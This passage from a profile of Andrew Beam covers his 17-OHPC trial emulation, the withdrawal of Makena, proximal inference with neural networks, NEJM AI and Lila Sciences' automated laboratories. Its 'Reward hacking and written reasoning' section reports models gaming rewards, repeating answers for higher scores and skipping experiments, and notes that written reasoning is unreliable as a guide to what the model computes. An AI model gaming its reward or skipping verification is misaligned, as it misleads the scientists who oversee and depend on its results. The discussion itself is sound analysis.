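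Beam describes the method as target trial emulation, in which researchers design the randomised trial they would like to run and then imitate it with existing records. The abstract calls the study a retrospective cohort study with propensity score matching, which is the statistical part of the same procedure. It works like this:

1. The researchers write down the trial's rules: who can enter, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what outcome to count. Beam's group followed the rules of PROLONG, which enrolled women who were carrying one baby and had previously had a spontaneous preterm birth.
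2. They look for people in the records who would have qualified, in this case 4,422.
3. They divide them by treatment. Here, 568 (12.8%) received 17-OHPC. Everyone's clock should start at the same point in pregnancy. A woman who has an injection at 30 weeks has already avoided giving birth before then, and the drug shouldn't get credit for that.
4. They try to make up for the missing randomisation. For each woman they estimate a propensity score, e(x) = P(treated | x), the probability that someone with her recorded characteristics x would get the drug. They then match treated women with untreated women who have similar scores.
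5. They compare outcomes in the matched groups, and repeat the analysis under other assumptions to see if the answer changes.

Before matching, women who took the drug had more preterm births than those who didn't, as one would expect if doctors gave it to the women they were most worried about. After matching, the preterm birth rates were 26.3% with the drug and 23.8% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

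The FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER)* has the matching figures for the two randomised trials. A relative risk below 1 favours the drug.

| Study | Participants | Preterm with 17-OHPC | Preterm without | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 trial | 463 | 37% | 55% | 0.68 (0.54–0.84) |
| PROLONG | 1,708 | 23% | 22% | 1.06 (0.88–1.28) |
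| Hakim and colleagues, after matching | 4,422 before matching | 26.3% | 23.8% | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) |

The 2003 result looks like the outlier, and its placebo group may be the reason. The trial's designers had expected 37% of women on placebo to give birth early, but 55% did. Among women who got the drug, 37% did, the rate the designers had expected without it. Covis, which owned Makena by the time of the withdrawal hearing, had a different explanation. About 61% of the women in PROLONG were in Russia or Ukraine, and Covis argued that they were at lower risk and so had less to gain. FDA scientists looked for a benefit among American women, Black women and others at higher risk, and didn't find one.

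Beam called his group's finding very robust. The sensitivity analyses support him to the extent that none of those reported showed a benefit. But some suggested the drug raised the risk, which could mean matching had not removed all the differences between the groups. If the treated women were still at higher risk in ways the records didn't show, this could also have hidden a modest benefit. The emulation is convincing mainly because a large randomised trial had nearly the same result.

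### Did the FDA rely on it?

On the podcast, Beam said the FDA had cited the study as "one of the key pieces of evidence" for taking Makena off the market. The FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) include the study among five observational studies that staff found in a search of the medical literature, and plot its result beside those of the trials. At the hearing, the FDA statistician Laura Lee Johnson put the study among the three strongest observational studies the agency had reviewed, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

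"Key" is too strong, though. Beam told the story as if his group's paper came out before PROLONG, but the manufacturer had announced the trial's failure in March 2019. That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. The FDA proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, almost 15 months before the study by Hakim and colleagues appeared. The agency relied mainly on PROLONG, with the observational studies as supporting evidence.

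FDA staff were also wary of this kind of research. When Covis offered to run observational studies to show that Makena worked, the staff replied that only another randomised, placebo-controlled trial could show this, because researchers don't know all the causes of preterm birth and so can't adjust for them. They also dismissed a study of insurance claims by Carter and colleagues (2019), in which women who started the drug early and took it regularly had fewer preterm births. Such women may well differ from others in their health habits, which claims don't record.

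In October 2022, a second panel of advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawing Makena (BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis' Makena from the Market*). The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, and its commissioner, Robert Califf, called it "tragic" that there was no effective alternative (Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023)). Beam said he was never excited about patients having fewer options, but that nobody should pay $10,000 for a drug that has side effects and doesn't work.

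### When the confounder is missing

Propensity scores can balance only recorded characteristics. Proximal inference is a way to estimate an effect when an important characteristic is missing, provided the data include indirect traces of it. *Deep Learning Methods for Proximal Inference via Maximum Moment Restriction* (Kompa, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) adapted this method to neural networks. Beam was the senior author and Robins a co-author. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference formerly called NIPS.

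One of their test problems was about airline tickets. An analyst wants to know how the price A affects sales Y. Demand U, which rises in holiday seasons, raises both, so high prices can coincide with high sales. The analyst has no measure of demand but has two proxies. Fuel cost Z is related to the price and affects sales only through it. The number of visits to a booking website, W, reflects demand but does not depend on the price.

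The method looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies

E[Y | A = a, Z = z] = ∫ h(a, w) p(w | a, z) dw

On the left are average sales at a given price and fuel cost. On the right is the average of h over the website visits seen at that price and fuel cost. (The full version also includes any confounders that the analyst has measured.) If h makes the two sides equal for every a and z, and the assumptions about the proxies hold, then average sales if the airline set the price at a for everyone are

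E[Yᵃ] = E[h(a, W)]

The second average is over all website visits, not just those where the price was a, which removes the association between price and demand.

Finding h is hard, because small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. Kompa and colleagues used a neural network for h and trained it to minimise

1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ rᵢ rⱼ kᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

plus a penalty on large weights. Here rᵢ = yᵢ − h(aᵢ, wᵢ) is the network's error on observation i, and kᵢⱼ is close to 1 if observations i and j have similar prices and fuel costs and close to 0 if they don't. If the network consistently underestimates sales at some combination of price and fuel cost, the errors there all have the same sign, their products are positive and the total goes up. Random errors tend to cancel out. Ordinary training penalises every error, whereas this penalises errors that form a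 pattern across prices and fuel costs.

They tested this version and a variant that includes the i = j terms. On the ticket problem, the version above had the lowest error at all four sample sizes, from 1,000 to 50,000, and the variant came a close second. The other test used images of hearts in which a hidden factor affected both the heart's vertical position and the outcome. One of the two versions was best at every sample size, and a network with the same architecture but ordinary training came second to last. The comparison with that network is the most relevant to Beam's 2019 argument, because the networks differed in what they were trained to do, not in how powerful they were.

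Both tests used simulated data, where the researchers knew the right answer and had built in suitable proxies. In a hospital, researchers would have to argue that a given measurement is related to the patient's hidden condition and unaffected by the treatment, and they couldn't prove this from the data. Kompa and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that the methods needed more validation before doctors could safely use them. They also hoped to add a second bridge function, so that the estimate would be correct if either function was. Work on such "doubly robust" estimators continues, for instance in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), which cites their paper.

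### Uncertainty and newborns

Beam also returned to uncertainty, a theme of his dissertation. Exaly's list of his publications, *Andrew L Beam* (2024), includes two papers on it from 2021. One was about how medical models should communicate uncertainty. The other tested coverage, or how often the range a model gives contains the true value. A 95% range should contain it 95% of the time, and a doctor who relies on one that contains it less often will be overconfident.

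Beam had more ambitious plans for neonatal intensive care. He wanted to build neural networks that combined several kinds of data from the babies' care, such as X-rays, ultrasound scans, clinical notes and continuous monitor readings, to help doctors anticipate problems. Kristyn Beam worked with him on many of the neonatal projects. The neonatal papers on Exaly's list, which runs to early 2024, are mostly more conventional. They cover what insurers spend on preterm babies, which medicines the children take in their first two years, and how reliably billing codes identify a chronic lung disease common among them. Beam described much of this work as fairly traditional epidemiology.

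## NEJM AI and Lila Sciences, 2022 to 2026

### Founding NEJM AI

On 30 March 2023, Beam and five other editors announced NEJM AI in the New England Journal of Medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Beam, Drazen and colleagues, 2023) described the new journal as a forum for evidence about medical AI and debate about its limits. Kohane became editor-in-chief, with Beam and Raj Manrai as co-deputy editors. Beam and Manrai also hosted the journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds.

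In the Harvard Gazette's *New journal, podcast take a closer look at artificial intelligence in medicine*, Beam said the three of them wanted somewhere to "kick the tires" on medical AI and work out when it was safe to use. He also feared that systems like ChatGPT, which had learned from the internet, would spread the internet's prejudices through healthcare and hurt people whom the healthcare system already served badly.

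Healthcare Innovation's *New England Journal of Medicine Wades Into Artificial Intelligence* quotes the editors at length on two difficulties they expected. The first was the breadth of the subject, since AI was already being used in everything from doctors' notes to insurance claims. The second was that the people who understood these systems best often had a financial interest in them, and only a handful of developers had hands-on experience of the largest models. The editors therefore decided to rely on disclosure rather than bar authors or editors with financial ties.

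The editors were stricter about evidence and said new AI tools would generally have to meet the same standards as other medical technologies. They singled out "dataset shift", a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may do worse at another hospital with different machines or sicker patients.

The journal launched on 12 December 2023. In NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), executive editor Charlotte Haug said the journal wanted trials that tested AI tools against an established standard. The journal also publishes benchmark datasets that anyone can use for free. The cardiologist David Ouyang, who screens many of the heart papers, soon joined Beam and Manrai as a deputy editor. Cedars-Sinai's *Smidt Heart Institute Expert Named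 Deputy Editor of NEJM AI* describes his appointment.

Beam also co-signed a launch editorial, led by the computer scientist Daphne Koller, on whether authors could use large language models. Some journals had banned or restricted the use of these models. Koller, Beam and their colleagues encouraged their use, provided that authors acknowledged it and took full responsibility for the content. They argued that the models could improve scientific work and help researchers who are not native English speakers.

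The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes a similar but more cautious position. In *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, the committee accepts AI for correcting grammar but wants editors to consider the context when authors use it to generate content. It also warns that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked, which weakens any policy based on disclosure.

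NEJM Group's *NEJM AI Grand Rounds* page still listed Beam as co-host in November 2026, although its biography of him gave his old job at Harvard.

### Why Beam left for Lila

Beam told NEJM AI Grand Rounds in July 2025 that AI had always been his main interest and healthcare the "sandbox" for it. When he started his lab in 2019, he thought he could still do frontier AI research at a university. By early 2024 he no longer thought so, because the work needed far more computing power than a university could offer. He was happy at Harvard and thought academia still had plenty of interesting problems, but they weren't the ones he wanted to work on. He also said he was "getting the startup itch again".

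Lila was another Flagship Pioneering company. According to Nangia's *Lila Sciences* (2025), Flagship created it in 2023 by merging two AI projects, one in biology and one in materials science. The founders included Molly Gibson, whom Beam knew from Generate, and Ben Kompa, lead author of the proximal inference paper. Beam had been advising the company, and two of his doctoral students worked there. He joined after satisfying himself that Lila was building AI for its own sake and not just using it to find a drug.

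Lila announced itself in March 2025 and had raised $550 million by that December. Beam has since moved from being on leave from his faculty job to the adjunct post, though the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health still lists him as on leave from his Harvard Medical School position.

### Why reading isn't enough

Beam's scientific case for Lila starts with the computing power needed to improve language models. The models improve predictably with more of it, but each further gain of the same size takes about ten times as much, so three more gains would take 1,000 times as much. He also thinks AI companies have used up most of the internet's text, so they need a new source of data.

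In his second argument, Beam applies a point he made about hospital records in 2019 to language models. A model trained on existing text can list the hypotheses that fit what people have written, but choosing between them requires strong assumptions or an experiment. Reading more papers may not help, because the scientific literature is, in Beam's words, "a record of a debate under varying incentive structures". Researchers present their findings in the best light and play down whatever doesn't fit. The dispute over 17-OHPC, for example, took a second large trial to settle.

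Scientific papers also report experiments, though, which weakens the argument. A model learns something about cause and effect from a report of a well-run randomised trial, without running the trial. Beam's point applies best to questions that nobody has tested or on which published experiments have given conflicting results.

### The laboratory as a verifier

Newer "reasoning" models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This needs a verifier to check each answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run code, but for many scientific questions, Beam said, "nature has to be the verifier". Lila is building laboratories to do the checking.

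Beam described how this works in a July 2026 Latent Space interview, *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, alongside Rafa Gómez-Bombarelli, Lila's chief scientific officer for physical sciences. Lila starts with a model that another organisation has trained and released. Given a goal, such as an antibody for a particular target, the model reasons in text and calls software, perhaps to predict how a protein will fold. It can call laboratory instruments in the same way.

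Most experiments take place on plastic plates with 96 or 384 small wells. The plates float on a magnetic track between instruments, and robot arms lift them on and off. The measurements go back to the model, which can plan another round. The reasoning, instructions and results all become training data.

People still do some of the work. Taking the cap off a test tube is hard to automate, and sloshing liquid can shift a plate enough for a robot arm to miss it. Some instruments run on Windows 95, so Lila has an AI model operate them by looking at the screen. Beam said the system couldn't yet do fully open-ended experiments, though that was the goal.

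Speed is another limit, because some biological experiments take days or weeks, while a calculation may take seconds. Beam pointed out that "you can't make the ribosome go faster". One way around this is to train several specialist models in parallel, each at the pace of its own experiments, and then combine what they learn in a central model.

Beam said Lila had built up 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, of experimentally verified scientific reasoning. The total is a poor guide to how many experiments Lila has run, because it includes the model's own reasoning and instructions as well as the results, and one measurement can come with pages of reasoning.

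Beam also defended training on many fields when one of the hosts quoted a question from Sri Kosuri of Octant Bio, a drug discovery company: if you need the data to train the model, what do you need the model for once you have the data? Beam answered that this was a fair objection to a narrow model, but that coding assistants got better by training on far more than code, and he expects the same in science. He said that Lila's general model often beat its specialist ones, but that the company had not studied what carried over between fields.

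### What Lila says it has achieved

All the results below are Lila's own claims. Nangia noted in December 2025 that the company had released no data on its main discoveries.

In 2025 Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, said that three people with no expertise in mRNA had used the company's system to find, in four months, sequences that produced more than three times as much protein as those in the Moderna or BioNTech COVID vaccines. He also said two scientists had found catalysts for making hydrogen that performed about as well as platinum and cost a thousandth as much. Lila also reported hundreds of new antibodies and other binding molecules, and a material for capturing carbon dioxide.

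By July 2026 Beam was putting the mRNA improvement at about tenfold. He also told Latent Space that an in-house expert with about 40 papers on catalysts had found the model's first suggestions boring and its later ones stupid, but the later ones turned out to be the best catalysts without platinum-group metals that Lila had made. Gómez-Bombarelli described Lila's method for testing materials that absorb gas, which handles 96 samples in about an hour. The standard method takes about a day per sample, so Lila's is roughly 2,300 times faster.

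Beam described Lila's work on CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack other cells, usually cancerous ones. Doctors normally remove the cells, engineer them and put them back. A newer version reprograms them inside the body, using mRNA wrapped in a tiny ball of fat. AbbVie paid $2.1 billion for Capstan, a company with promising animal data on this approach. Beam said two or three people at Lila had got better results in monkeys in about six months, at a tenth of the usual cost.

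The six months don't include Lila's earlier work developing the three main ingredients separately, and the team could aim at results that Capstan had already shown were possible. Beam also compared Lila's data with Capstan's reported data, which is weaker evidence than testing the two treatments side by side. Lila doesn't plan to run a clinical trial itself, so a partner would have to test whether the treatment works in people.

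### Reward hacking and written reasoning

A model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learns to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. This can still happen when the reward comes from a laboratory experiment. If a model is rewarded when a sample glows, because glowing is supposed to show that a drug has reached its target, it could learn to pick chemicals that glow by themselves.

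A Latent Space host worried that models could hack physical experiments in ways they couldn't hack a computation, and Beam said he agreed completely. He didn't give an example of this happening at Lila, but he described other training failures, which he was careful not to call reward hacking. One model swore in its reasoning when a user kept asking it to change the layout of a plate. Others repeated their final answer over and over, which for some reason could earn a higher reward.

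The failure most relevant to Lila's plan was that models sometimes answered without running the experiment. Beam said this was "not a bad strategy" in some cases where Lila could already judge the answer, perhaps from an earlier experiment. Skipping the experiment is fine if the model has learned the chemistry, but it would be a bad habit to carry into a new problem, where the experiment is the only way to find the answer.

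Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal which of these is happening. Beam called written reasoning "an unreliable narrator" of the computation inside the model. He left open how much Lila should rely on that reasoning, and how much on the experiment, when nobody knows what a right answer looks like. Trusting the experiment is the better default, but it works only if the measurement means what people think it means. In the glowing-chemical example, an accurate instrument would still lead to the wrong conclusion.

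Gómez-Bombarelli said that staff had approved the model's decisions until about three months before the interview, and now spent less and less time checking its ideas. He thought the main safety risks were accidents, such as overflowing an instrument or mixing the wrong chemicals, and didn't expect the model to propose an extremely toxic chemical. Lila can also limit which equipment a model knows about. Beam agreed that a private laboratory was easier to control than a public chatbot, but said the company couldn't put off safety work because abilities can appear suddenly.

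### Testing Beam's forecasts

On NEJM AI Grand Rounds in July 2025, Beam said he considered diagnosis largely solved. He used "diagnosis" to mean estimating how likely each disease is given a patient's symptoms, even when the description is incomplete or the system has to ask for more. The evidence since then mostly supports him. General models did well in the 2026 Nature Medicine study, both in realistic conversations and on exam questions.

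Beam's claim holds for working out what a set of symptoms means, but in a hospital someone must first notice the symptoms in time, which is a separate problem. Suchi Saria, who founded the company Bayesian Health and works on detecting sepsis early, discussed this problem on the podcast in August 2026. According to NEJM Group's summary, the warning signs can stay hidden in a noisy electronic record, and a model that does well on past records is only a starting point.

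He also guessed that AI would learn to use a mouse and keyboard reliably within about a year, given 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought this would matter more to healthcare than anything else over the next one to three years, because an AI that can operate a hospital workstation can place orders and do much of the paperwork.

He was broadly right about the direction. A year later, Lila had AI operating old Windows machines, and the company Doctronic was using autonomous AI to renew prescriptions. Hospitals have been slower to hand over clinical work. Saria said that AI tools were increasingly used to prepare for visits, transcribe conversations and support billing, but that comparatively few directly helped clinicians care for patients. Beam's three years run until mid-2028, so it is too early to judge his larger forecast. But his idea that such tasks would be solved as a by-product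 of AI getting better at using computers looks too simple, because a hospital also has to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

Beam expected progress on diseases that nobody can yet explain or treat to take five to ten years, or until 2030 to 2035. It is too early to judge this prediction. He thought progress would require new measuring devices as well as better AI, and compared today's medical records to black-and-white television in the 1940s. Drugs discovered faster would still have to go through clinical trials. When the Latent Space hosts pressed him on this, he accepted that no one company could fix the problem, but said better drug candidates would at least mean fewer failures.

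Beam's boldest claim was that no language model would work out the science of 2050 just by reading today's papers. Mathematics is already an exception. In 2026 AI models proved, without a laboratory, conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This fits his view of verifiers, since a computer can check a proof line by line, but it also shows how far a model can go beyond the existing literature when its results are easy to check.

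In experimental science, his claim has held up so far. Lila's discoveries all depended on laboratory tests, as does the work of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes and tests new materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that people still decide what to test next. Automation also doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Other scientists disputed a 2023 A-Lab paper's interpretation of its measurements, and Gómez-Bombarelli said the episode showed that AI science had to meet the same standards as any other.

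One of Beam's favourite stories complicates the claim. Emily Whitehead, one of the first children treated with CAR-T, nearly died from her body's reaction to it. She survived because a doctor knew, from his own daughter's arthritis, of a drug that could calm that reaction. The knowledge already existed in another branch of medicine, so a model trained on the medical literature might have suggested the drug, although giving it to her was still an experiment. There may be many more discoveries like this in papers that no one person has read.

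### Who should check medical AI?

Beam told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that academics were uniquely well placed to evaluate medical AI. He saw "a lot of perverse incentives" outside universities and wanted academics to be "trusted auditors" who could find out whether the technology helped patients.

Beam was by then an executive at an AI company, but he was arguing for outsiders to have more power over companies, which is hardly self-serving. Lila's main business is scientific discovery rather than selling diagnostic tools to hospitals. But the podcast on which he made this argument had four sponsors, Microsoft, Viz.ai, Lyric and Elevance Health, all with business interests in healthcare or AI. At least eight of the ten guests NEJM Group lists from January to October 2026 worked for a company or ran one.

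NEJM AI's founding policy provides for this kind of overlap by letting people with financial ties write for and edit the journal if they disclose those ties. Disclosure tells readers about a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Still, the policy makes sense because people who build these systems know things that outsiders don't. Xiao Liu, a researcher at the University of Birmingham and Microsoft AI, said on the podcast that seeing products developed from the inside had changed her understanding of how to put them into practice.

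Academics have incentives too. Beam's complaint that scientists publish the most flattering version of their results is mostly about academics, and a professor who has spent years developing a model may be as reluctant as a company to find fault with it. Above all, evaluators need to have no stake in the result and to have access to the system and the data. Universities can often provide evaluators with no stake, but they depend on companies and hospitals for much of the access.

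Lila could help by following Beam's own advice. He told Latent Space that the company had about 1,000 scientific training environments, which can also test other companies' models. He said it would almost certainly release some of them. Outsiders could then compare models on Lila's problems, but to check its claims about catalysts and CAR-T, they would also need the experimental data and enough detail to repeat the work.
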